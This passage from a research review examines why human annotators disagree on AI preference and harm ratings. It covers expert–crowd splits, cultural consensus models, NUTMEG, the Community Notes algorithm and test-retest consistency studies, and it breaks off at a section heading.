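Each pool had only two people, so a disagreement within a pool left no majority. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. The pools chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these pairs. On another 14.4 percent, one pool called a tie and the other picked a winner. In a second dataset, a benchmark's designers and a group of recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5 percent of the cases where each group was unanimous.

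These reversals don't prove that experts and crowd workers have different standards. Suppose all four annotators agree about which response is better, but each makes a mistake 18 percent of the time. Leaving ties aside, two unanimous pools would then choose opposite winners about 9 percent of the time. A better test would use all the pairs with two votes for each response. If experts and crowd workers judge alike, a third of those pairs should have both experts on one side and both crowd workers on the other. A much larger share would show that the pools differ, but Jha doesn't report this figure.

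Three AI judges all agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by about 4 to 7 percentage points, which is some further evidence of a systematic difference. Noisier expert labels could also produce this gap. Jha initially favoured that explanation but withdrew it because it predicted a larger gap for the more consistent judges, but their gap was smaller.

Despite the reversals, experts and crowd workers ranked the six language models in MultiPref identically. Errors and differences of taste can cancel out when a model's score averages thousands of comparisons. Flags are assigned to prompts individually, without that averaging, so hiring a different pool of annotators could change which prompts are flagged.

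Disagreement among experts may also reflect different professional principles. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm. The intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for fair reliability.

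In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different approaches:

- Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and gave the highest ratings overall.
- Expert B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help.
- Expert C emphasised cultural context and gave the lowest ratings overall.

The clearest example was a scale for whether the AI made its limits clear. Expert C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. As a result, Expert C scored 332 of the 360 responses at 2, while Expert A's scores ranged from 3 to 5.

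This is a real disagreement about what an AI should do, and averaging the scores would produce a standard that neither expert holds. But it affects nearly every response, so a flag based on this scale would mark almost the entire dataset. A developer could learn from the flag that the scoring standard is contested, but not which messages raise contested questions. Instructions that required an explicit reminder could remove most of the split, although someone would first have to decide whether to require one.

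Disagreement also varied slightly by topic. A typical rating was 0.60 points from the average for responses about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for those about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different levels of risk. But only one of the three experts represented each approach, so professional principles are hard to separate from personal rating habits. The experts were also interviewed after they gave their ratings, so they may have partly reconstructed their reasons.

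### When several answers are acceptable

Annotators who find both responses acceptable may still disagree when they have to choose one. The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues avoided this by letting participants accept any number of responses. The researchers took topics from Malaysian forums and social media, generated prompts about them, and had three language models answer each prompt. They intended one response to agree with the user, one to disagree and one to balance both sides, though the responses didn't always do so.

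At least two of the three responses won majority acceptance on 79 percent of the 107 prompts, about what random acceptance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, so the acceptance rate p is 0.649. If each person accepted each response independently with probability p, at least two of three people would accept a given response with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or 0.717. Using 0.717 as p in the same formula gives a 0.805 probability that at least two of the three responses would win a majority.

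| Result for a prompt | Observed | Expected from random acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three responses accepted by a majority | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| One response accepted by a majority | 19.6% | 17.2% |
| No response accepted by a majority | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| Two or three responses accepted unanimously | 21.5% | 18.3% |

With 107 prompts, chance could easily explain all of these differences. The main figure therefore can't show that several views are valid, though thoughtful people could produce the same totals.

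Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance by calculating how often each participant's accepted responses also had majority support. The rates ranged from 71 to 100 percent, and participants who accepted more responses didn't have noticeably lower rates. But random acceptance would also pass this check. If one participant accepts a response and the other two each accept it at random with probability p, the chance that at least one of them accepts it is 1 − (1 − p)², or 88 percent. That chance doesn't depend on how many responses the first participant accepts.

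The written justifications are better evidence because random clicking would not produce relevant reasons. One prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the demands of a career. Another prompt was about using Malay, the national language, in a private company. Everyone accepted the practical answer, and two also valued an explanation of the tension between national identity and business norms.

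In both cases, participants had sensible reasons for accepting a response that a single-winner rule would discard. But the paper gives only four such examples, chosen to illustrate the point, and doesn't count how many justifications of this kind the participants wrote. The examples are also little evidence of conflicts of value, because people who accept both practical advice and a discussion of principles may find both useful. Because the researchers chose prompts where cultural or religious background might matter, there are no ordinary factual prompts for comparison.

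The question about the year of Malaysia's independence, which is an illustration in the paper and not a reported result, shows what justifications could add. Someone might accept 1963 because Sabah and Sarawak joined the federation that year, which is a reason others can check and understand. Without justifications, that answer would count as the same vote as one from someone who accepts 1963 because the date sounds familiar.

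### Variation as an end in itself

Researchers who favour keeping every label have usually argued that it makes models more accurate or better calibrated. In *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* ("Selbstzweck" is German for "an end in itself"), Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) argue that human label variation expresses the plurality of human values, and that developers should preserve it for that reason even if it doesn't improve a model's scores.

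On this view, collecting preferences is more like running a survey than measuring quality, so developers should decide which population they want to represent, recruit annotators to match it and publish each person's labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that a system that must give one answer could follow the example of courts, which issue a single ruling but also publish dissenting opinions.

The argument depends on separating variation from error, because a misclick doesn't reflect the annotator's values. Xu and colleagues accept this distinction but acknowledge that nobody can yet draw it reliably. They also cite *Diverging Preferences* for the claim that less than a quarter of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 come from pure annotation error. But that study had no category for annotators' own mistakes, so it can't support the claim.

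Fleisig and colleagues share the aim of preserving minority views but identify several problems with how perspectivists pursue it, including quality control. Developers have traditionally used agreement to detect spam and carelessness, so they need another method if they want to keep disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves and adding control items on which no reasonable person would disagree. These items can identify inattentive annotators, but they probably underestimate how often careful people make mistakes on hard questions.

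Researchers also rarely state how much disagreement is acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator could reasonably label "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". The limits are harder to set for hate speech, where different groups may disagree about what the term means. If researchers don't state the limits, the mix of annotators who happen to take part determines them.

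The purpose of a task also affects which disagreements matter. Disagreement is part of the answer when a task asks for annotators' own opinions, but it may mean that the rules are unclear when the task asks them to apply a fixed set of rules. Even a small change in the question can turn a factual judgment into a normative one. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less likely to say that the outfit broke the code than that it had the features described.

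Fleisig and colleagues object that tailoring answers to each user could reinforce misinformation the user already believes, even though it may seem to avoid these decisions because nobody's view has to win. They argue that developers should decide openly whether a task has a correct answer and whose judgment counts. For medical facts, that might mean relying on doctors, whereas everyone in a community should have a say in its norms. A developer who followed this advice would have to classify at least the broad type of question before collecting votes, which a flag is meant to make unnecessary.

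## Statistical models that look for groups among annotators

Comparing the same annotators' answers to many questions can show whether they belong to opposing camps, which a single split vote can't. Three methods use these answers. Cultural consensus theory tests whether a group shares one set of answers. NUTMEG separates careless labels from disagreement between known groups. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, identifies notes that opposing camps both find helpful.

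None of these methods uses any information about whether a question has a correct answer. If a quiz about vaccines and a survey about abortion produced the same pattern of responses, each method would give the same result for both. The methods can show that people divide into groups, but people also divide into groups over facts, so finding groups doesn't show that a question is contested.

### Testing for a shared answer key

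Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced cultural consensus theory in 1986 for researchers who don't know a group's answers in advance. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) compares the researchers' task to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it. The theory assumes that people who agree more with the rest of the group know more of the answers.

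The original model covers true-or-false questions. Each person knows the group's answer with probability D, called competence, and otherwise guesses. If the guesses are unbiased, two people with competences D₁ and D₂ agree on a share (1 + D₁D₂)/2 of the questions. For example, people with competences of 0.8 and 0.5 agree on 70 percent. Doubling that share and subtracting one removes the agreement due to guessing and leaves D₁D₂, which is 0.4 in this example.

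The agreement matrix is a grid of these corrected scores for every pair of people. If everyone uses the same answer key, each score is the product of the two people's competences, so a single list of competences explains the whole grid. An eigenvector is a list with one number per person, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the grid that list explains. A shared key should produce one large eigenvalue and several small ones due to chance. The usual rule of thumb is that the group has one answer key if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second.

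This rule can miss real camps. The table shows the ratio for invented populations in which everyone knows their own camp's answers and never makes a mistake.

| Population | Ratio of first to second eigenvalue | One key by the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal camps that differ on half the questions | 1 | No |
| Two equal camps that differ on a quarter of the questions | 3 | Yes |
| Two equal camps that differ on a tenth of the questions | 9 | Yes |
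| Camps of 80 and 20 percent that differ on half the questions | 4 | Yes |
| Two equal camps that differ on every question | No limit, because the second is zero | Yes |

If only a tenth of a developer's prompts were contested, two groups with firmly opposed views would easily look like one group. In the 80–20 population, the first eigenvector gives everyone in the minority a competence of zero, the same score as someone who guesses every answer. A researcher who looked only at that eigenvector would mistake the minority's real disagreement for noise.

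Camps that differ on every question are easier to spot, because one gets positive scores and the other negative. But some versions of the method discard the signs. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to the World Values Survey and used the absolute value of each person's score as their competence. Two exactly opposed camps would then look equally competent, and the estimated "consensus" would fall between them. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that a high score means closeness to the majority's answers, not better knowledge of the culture.

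### Low ratios on factual questions

A low ratio doesn't show that a question is contested either. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) calculated the ratio for eight groups of people who answered questions with known answers.

| Questions | People | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 51 people in an MIT class | 2.76 |
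| US state capitals | 32 people in a Princeton laboratory | 2.62 |
| US state capitals | 33 people in an MIT laboratory | 3.32 |
| General knowledge | 39 people online | 2.81 |
| Prices of 90 artworks | 20 MIT graduate students | 2.70 |
| Prices of the same artworks | 20 art professionals | 8.92 |
| Whether skin lesions were malignant | Two groups of dermatologists | 10.26 and 6.73 |

Four of the eight groups had ratios below 3. The artworks give the clearest comparison, because students and professionals judged the same 90 pieces. The students had never taken an art course, and their ratio was less than a third of the professionals'. Guessing weakens the common pattern in people's answers, so the ratio depends on how much they know as well as on whether they share an answer key.

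Factual mistakes can also divide people consistently. Each statement about state capitals named the state's most populous city, as in "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" (the capital is Harrisburg). People who assume that the biggest city is the capital would keep disagreeing with people who know the answers, so the two groups would seem to have different answer keys. McCoy and Prelec didn't test whether this explains the low ratios.

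The researchers found that a model with one answer key recovered the correct answers well, even for groups below the threshold, so a ratio under 3 doesn't mean that a group needs two keys. But the model's success depended partly on how the questions were phrased, because it relied on people's tendency to answer "true". When the researchers swapped "true" and "false" on half of the questions, which didn't change what people knew, the model did no better than chance on four datasets.

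### Several answer keys

Later versions of cultural consensus theory allow several answer keys and assign each person to one of them. In the version that Gürkan and Suchow describe, a person's rating starts from their group's answer. The model then adds random error, larger for difficult questions and smaller for competent people, and adjusts for habits such as avoiding the ends of the scale. If one group associates leadership with decisiveness and another with collaboration, the model can give each its own key instead of treating the smaller group as ignorant.

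Researchers have used eigenvalues to count the groups, but Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, point out that this method assumes few answers are missing. That is a serious problem for preference data, where most annotators see only a small fraction of the items. Gürkan and Suchow instead estimated the number of groups while fitting the model. In a survey that asked 2,105 US adults 62 questions about AI, they found four groups, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members.

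One group was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and another was consistently more negative. But the survey mixed questions that depend on values, such as whether using deepfakes was responsible, with questions that evidence could help answer, such as how much AI had contributed to distrust in vaccines. The model used the same four groups for both, so a developer couldn't tell just from the groups' disagreement which kind of question divided them.

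### Separating carelessness from group differences

Cultural consensus theory infers groups from the annotators' answers, whereas NUTMEG starts with known groups and estimates which disagreements between them are real. NUTMEG builds on MACE, a 2013 model which assumes that an annotator either gives the correct label or falls back on a personal habit, such as labelling most comments "harmless". Like the older Dawid–Skene model, MACE allows only one correct label per item, so it counts a minority's sincere dissent as error.

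Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, keep most of MACE's structure but allow each group its own correct label. Their model assumes that labels arise in four steps:

1. Each group gets a "true" label for each item, with every label equally likely.
2. Each annotator is either attentive or careless on an item. The probability of being attentive is that annotator's competence.
3. An attentive annotator gives their group's true label.
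4. A careless annotator picks a label at random, according to their own habits.

The software then uses the annotators' actual labels to estimate each annotator's competence and each group's true labels. In the model, an attentive annotator always gives the group's label, so all disagreement within a group counts as carelessness. If the groups are men and women, the model cannot represent a sincere political disagreement among the women.

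Ivey and colleagues tested the model on simulated data, for which they knew the truth. They created 150 annotators, split 80–20 between a majority and a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels each. Five annotators labeled each item. The researchers varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from 0 to 100 percent, and the average rate of carelessness from 0 to 25 percent.

On simulated annotators, NUTMEG's estimates of competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As disagreement between the groups increased, the older methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. This is good evidence that the model can separate carelessness from group differences when its assumptions hold. But the simulated annotators behaved much as the model assumes, and real annotators may not.

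NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely disagreed, and underestimated it when they nearly always did. Ivey and colleagues suggest that stray labels have more influence at these extremes. The model's starting assumption that the groups' labels are independent probably contributes too. With two possible labels, this assumption gives disagreement a 50 percent probability before any votes are counted.

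That assumption matters most when few annotators come from the minority. With an 80–20 split and five annotators per item, about a third of items have no label from the minority, and another 42 percent have only one. Suppose an item's only minority annotator disagrees with a clear majority, and that this annotator is careless 20 percent of the time, picking either label with equal probability when careless. The model would assign a 90 percent probability that the groups differ on that item. If the groups differ on only 5 percent of items, the correct probability is 32 percent. A developer who used NUTMEG to flag contested prompts would then flag many that weren't contested.

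More labels per item help, but NUTMEG needs many of them to recover a small group's labels. In another simulation, it recovered a minority's labels with 92 percent accuracy from five labels per item when the minority made up 30 percent of annotators. For a minority of 10 percent, it would have needed more than 15. The preference datasets described earlier have three to five labels per item.

The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by gender, age, race and education, used NUTMEG to clean their labels, and trained models to predict each group's judgments. These models predicted politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE labels or raw labels, but had no significant advantage on offensiveness. The researchers attribute this to people disagreeing about offensiveness in ways that didn't follow these groups. For instance, some annotators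 may object to an encouraging remark because it contains a swear word.

The choice of groups is therefore crucial, and it has to be made before NUTMEG is run. Ivey and colleagues suggest using groups that another method has inferred from people's labels, but they didn't test this. Even well-chosen groups wouldn't separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. If a developer grouped annotators by how much they trusted health agencies, NUTMEG could return a separate "true" answer for each group on whether vaccines cause autism.

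### How Community Notes finds common ground

Community Notes infers viewpoints from ratings, so nobody has to sort its users into groups. Contributors write notes that correct or add context to posts on X, and others rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which predicts rater u's rating of note n as

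r̂ = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- μ is the raters' general tendency to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness score, which decides whether X shows it.
- f_u and f_n are viewpoint factors. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings, which it codes as 1, 0.5 or 0. Raters who judge the same notes alike get similar factors. The algorithm also penalises large numbers, five times as heavily for helpfulness scores as for viewpoint factors. It therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can, and gives a high helpfulness score only to notes that raters on both sides support.

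The table shows three invented notes with ten ratings each. Raters in one camp have a factor of +1 and those in the other have −1. The example sets μ to 0.3 and assumes that no rater is unusually lenient. In the 2022 version, X shows a note if its helpfulness score is at least 0.40.

| Note | "Helpful" ratings, first camp | "Helpful" ratings, other camp | Viewpoint factor | Helpfulness score | Shown? |
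|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.49 | Yes |
| B | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| C | 10 of 10 | No ratings | 0.58 | 0.12 | No |

A simple vote would put note C first and note A last. The algorithm reverses the order because only A has support from both camps.

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether the chosen notes worked for people outside the programme. In one survey, Twitter users who saw a note the algorithm had chosen were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading post than users who saw no note. For notes chosen by a simple supermajority vote, the reduction was 22 percent. Republicans and Democrats both found the algorithm's choices more helpful than the alternatives. When the company showed notes to randomly selected users on the site, they were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or repost the annotated posts.

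The viewpoint factor also seems to capture a political division. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) re-estimated the model from 135 million ratings and compared the factors with independent measures of political position in 13 countries. In every country, the factor matched the main political divide. In the United States, about 95 percent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors on one side of zero, and about 95 percent of notes on posts by Democratic members had factors on the other side.

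The viewpoint factor is therefore an obvious candidate for a flag. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) already uses it to measure polarization in a note's ratings. A developer could run the same algorithm on annotators' ratings of model responses and flag responses with large factors. A large factor is clearer evidence than a split vote that people disagree along consistent lines.

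A low helpfulness score would make a worse flag because it can simply mean a note has too few ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the current penalty has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. Under that penalty, note A would score only 0.26 and would need about 36 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40. Roughly 530,000 undecided notes had met the core model's other requirements, and a third of them would have passed with enough additional ratings like the ones they already had.

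### When the division is over facts

People on Community Notes often divide over claims that evidence can settle. The notes are meant to correct or clarify misleading posts, yet most of those Wojcik and colleagues analysed had highly polarized ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that X had displayed only 12 percent of the notes that called a post misleading. Around the 2024 US presidential election, it displayed 6.9 percent of notes about the election, compared with 14.7 percent of all notes from the same period. For notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, the figure was 39 percent.

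Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 213 million ratings and compared topics. In the table, polarization is the average size of a note's factor on the main axis, which they interpret as left–right politics.

| Topic | Polarization | Notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 6.3% |
| Guns | 0.43 | 11.3% |
| COVID and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
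| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |

Notes about COVID and vaccines divided raters about as much as notes about guns, and more than notes about Israel and Gaza. Any threshold on this measure that flagged both guns and Gaza would therefore also flag vaccines. The comparison is rough, because the researchers assigned topics by keyword and every topic includes both factual and political claims. For example, a note about vaccines may concern side effects or the fairness of a mandate.

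Andreou and Sirivianos also found that one axis was not enough to describe how raters disagreed. Adding a second axis reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6 percent, while a third made almost no difference. Notes about COVID and the war in Ukraine were furthest from the centre of the second axis, which the researchers interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X showed 72 percent of those closest to the centre of this axis but 12 percent of those furthest from it. Some of the notes it didn't show may simply have been less helpful.

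The researchers estimated each rater's position without any notes about COVID or Ukraine, to check that the extra axis wasn't just a product of those two topics. The positions still helped predict how people rated notes on both topics. People therefore seem to bring a stable outlook to new claims, as they would if they were applying their values. The test doesn't prove that this outlook is trust in institutions, because the axis it produced matched the original one only weakly. But if it is, the camps differ partly in which sources they believe, and one camp can be consistently wrong about a fact.

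The camps also depend on who takes part. According to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), a small and unusually polarized minority of users casts a disproportionate share of the ratings. The 2022 algorithm ignored raters whose early ratings matched its provisional results less than 66 percent of the time. This rule and a check on the notes people had written together removed about half of all raters. The rule may have screened out careless raters, but it could also have screened out those with an unusual viewpoint.

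Raters can fail to agree even on a vote count, as they did over a false rumour about the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes posts claiming that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in an update. The Associated Press's automated feed had added other candidates' votes about a minute before Pratt's, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates, Pratt received 21,870 votes, more than either main rival.

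Contributors wrote 60 notes on posts that made the claim, and 51 of the notes corrected it. X showed none of them. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters hadn't reached a consensus. DiResta blames partisan distrust, which is probably right, although the essay doesn't report the raters' viewpoint factors. A flag based on this lack of consensus would have marked Pratt's vote total as contested, even though anyone could look it up in the county's records.

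## Asking the same annotator twice

Group models infer people's stable views from their labels on many different items. A more direct method is to ask the same annotator about the same item again days or weeks later and measure how often the two answers match, which is called test-retest consistency. In most of the few studies that measure it, people change at least a quarter of their answers, which means much of the disagreement between annotators doesn't come from settled views. But consistency can't identify contested questions by itself, because people also waver on questions about values and can give stable answers for reasons unrelated to values.

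### The reasoning and its first tests

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, propose measuring whether annotators agree with each other on each item and whether each annotator agrees with their own earlier answer. If annotators disagree with each other but give stable answers, the researchers infer a real difference in perspective. If annotators also change their own answers, the researchers suspect ambiguity, difficulty or carelessness.

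| | Annotators agree with each other | Annotators disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator repeats their answer | Straightforward item | Subjective item with several valid views |
| Annotators change their answers | Systematic error, or values that shifted between rounds | Ambiguous or difficult item, or careless work |

Few researchers collect the data this scheme needs. In September 2022, Abercrombie and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing. Only 56 of its more than 80,000 papers reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Many of the other papers involve no annotation, but the number is still very low. Where the interval between an annotator's first and second answers can be worked out, most papers repeated items within one session, when annotators may remember their earlier answers. None suggested that inconsistency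 could be useful for anything beyond quality control.

For their own experiment, the researchers chose 200 items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, 50 from each of four tasks. Sixteen crowd workers labelled the items twice, two weeks apart. The last column estimates how much of the disagreement between people is stable. Following the result of Saravanan and colleagues described earlier, it subtracts people's disagreement with themselves from their disagreement with each other.

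| Task | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 31.7% | 25.6% | 6.1 |
| Is the text positive, negative or objective? | 36.4% | 30.8% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 41.4% | 27.4% | 14.0 |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 23.8% | 19.5% | 4.3 |

Across all four tasks, two annotators disagreed 33 percent of the time, and an annotator asked twice changed their answer 26 percent of the time. These changes alone would therefore produce about three-quarters of the disagreement, even if no annotators held stable views that differed. Stable disagreement was highest on the inference task, which is about language, and less than half as high on offensiveness. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected social tasks such as offensiveness to be more subjective than linguistic ones.

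About half of the items had low agreement between annotators. Fewer than three in ten of those fell into the "subjective" cell, and the rest into the "ambiguous" one. But with only 16 annotators, the consistency rate for a single item has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and many items may therefore be in the wrong cell.

To test the scheme, two trained researchers read the items and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels were not significantly related to the measured consistency, and Abercrombie and colleagues concluded that the experiment failed to validate their theory. But the two researchers barely agreed on three of the four tasks, with kappas of 0.02, 0.11 and 0.26. Labels this unreliable could easily obscure a real relationship, so the test isn't strong evidence against the scheme.

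People are about as inconsistent when they judge hate speech. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), 22 German speakers fluent in English judged 96 texts twice, at least two weeks apart. They matched their own answers 74.5 percent of the time, with individual rates ranging from 20 to 92 percent. Guessing between two labels would give about 50 percent, so the person at 20 percent probably mixed up the options in one round.

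Individuals tended to change their answers on the same texts that divided annotators, with a correlation of 0.62 between annotators' agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other. The majority label stayed the same on 88 percent of texts, so it can be fairly repeatable even when many individual votes are not.

### Disputes that fade on a second look

A developer who flags items after one round of votes will also catch some that divided annotators only by chance. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had three annotators rate how subjective 1,000 texts were, from 0 to 100. They then picked 220 texts on which one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two, added 30 less disputed texts, and asked for new ratings after four months.

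Two annotators returned, and their scores on these 250 texts correlated at 0.68, up from below 0.25 the first time and close to their 0.63 on the full dataset. The researchers had selected most of the texts for extreme disagreement, and extreme results tend to be closer to the average the second time. A flag based on one round of votes selects prompts in the same way. One annotator also suspected that the order of the texts mattered, because a run of subjective texts made the next one seem more objective. The third annotator, who used the ends of the scale far more than the others, didn't return, so some of the original disputes may have persisted.

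Strong preferences may be more stable than weak ones. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat a total of 75 choices between two responses to their own ChatGPT queries after three days. They favoured the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it "much better" (73.9 percent), but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (58.6 percent). The sample is small enough that chance could explain the gap. If the gap is real, it gives some support to Zhang and colleagues' rule of counting a dispute only if at least one annotator has a strong preference, although about a quarter of the strong preferences weren't repeated either.

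### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that survey respondents' answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their answers to the same questions at another time. Many seemed to have no real opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. They appeared even though one might expect people's values to keep their answers to political questions stable.

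In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues apply this idea to the data that developers use to train language models. They sort annotators' responses into four kinds:

| Kind of response | Meaning | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
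| Measurement artifact | The annotator misread the response or misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | Train on it and preserve differences between people |

In a well-known medical example of a constructed preference, people choose differently when they hear that 90 percent of patients survive than when they hear that 10 percent die, although the facts are the same. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such answers, unlike non-attitudes, still contain some information because they show which considerations a person responds to.

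This scheme would change how a developer interprets a split vote. Methods that preserve several viewpoints would suit genuine preferences, but applying them to non-attitudes would treat noise as real disagreement.

### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these kinds of response in two existing datasets. The first was PRISM, in which participants held their own conversations with language models and scored the replies. PRISM has no planned repeats, so the researchers searched for places where the same person had rated replies to two nearly identical prompts. They used software to score how similar the prompts were in meaning and kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 out of 1. Of the 683 pairs they analysed, 136 (19.9 percent) had ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

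This isn't a true test-retest rate. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other pairs, annotators may have given different scores because the responses differed. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many of the 683 pairs were exact repeats, so we can't calculate a rate from the 44 cases.

An appendix gives a much higher figure, 54.9 percent, for a pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. That pool probably includes many cases in which several models answered one person's opening prompt, and a person can like one answer and dislike another without being inconsistent.

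The 44 exact repeats are better evidence that people change their ratings. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave an accurate answer about burying a geocache scores of 89 and 15. One person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the first two cases as non-attitudes. They classified the third as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. In a fourth case, which they classified as a measurement artifact, someone gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's words.

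| Type of prompt | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as a greeting | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Request to produce something | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four value-laden cases were constructed preferences. In the fourth, a model agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and the annotator scored its reply 63 one time and 85 the other. The researchers thought the annotator had a real view that wasn't fully settled. A developer who discarded every unstable answer would lose all four cases, so an unstable answer doesn't necessarily mean that no values are at stake.

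However, four cases are very few, and the link between the type of prompt and the type of response is partly circular. To decide whether a rating was a non-attitude, the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about that kind of content. They assumed that nobody could about a greeting, so unstable ratings of a greeting were bound to count as non-attitudes. Much of the strong link therefore follows from how they defined their categories, although they see it as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

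The greeting scores may also have varied because PRISM participants often rated several models' replies together. Someone who scored each reply against the others could rate the same greeting differently each time. Because the researchers classified only inconsistent cases, their table can't show whether people's ratings are less consistent on value-laden prompts than on factual ones.

### Similar prompts in PluriHarms

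The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), has many more ratings of each prompt but no repeated items. In it, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues lowered their similarity threshold to 0.7 and found seven pairs of similar prompts, which gave them 673 usable comparisons. In 240 of these (35.7 percent), the same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

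Many of those differences were reasonable. To create the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from completely harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of each, so two similar prompts can differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in four of the seven pairs differed in harm. In one pair, the first prompt was about how a school records and shares grades, and the second was about what personal details it keeps about pupils. In 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

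The three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of comparisons. The rate was 5 percent for two harmless questions about executives' education and 24 percent for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person rated 100 and 0.

One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and at least one decision is debatable. Ghafouri and colleagues expected equal ratings for a prompt that asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them" and one that asks for detailed steps. But for a pair about self-injury, they expected a lower rating for the prompt whose stated purpose was to avoid the risks. An annotator who applied that reasoning to the security prompts would count as inconsistent if the two ratings were far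 enough apart.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

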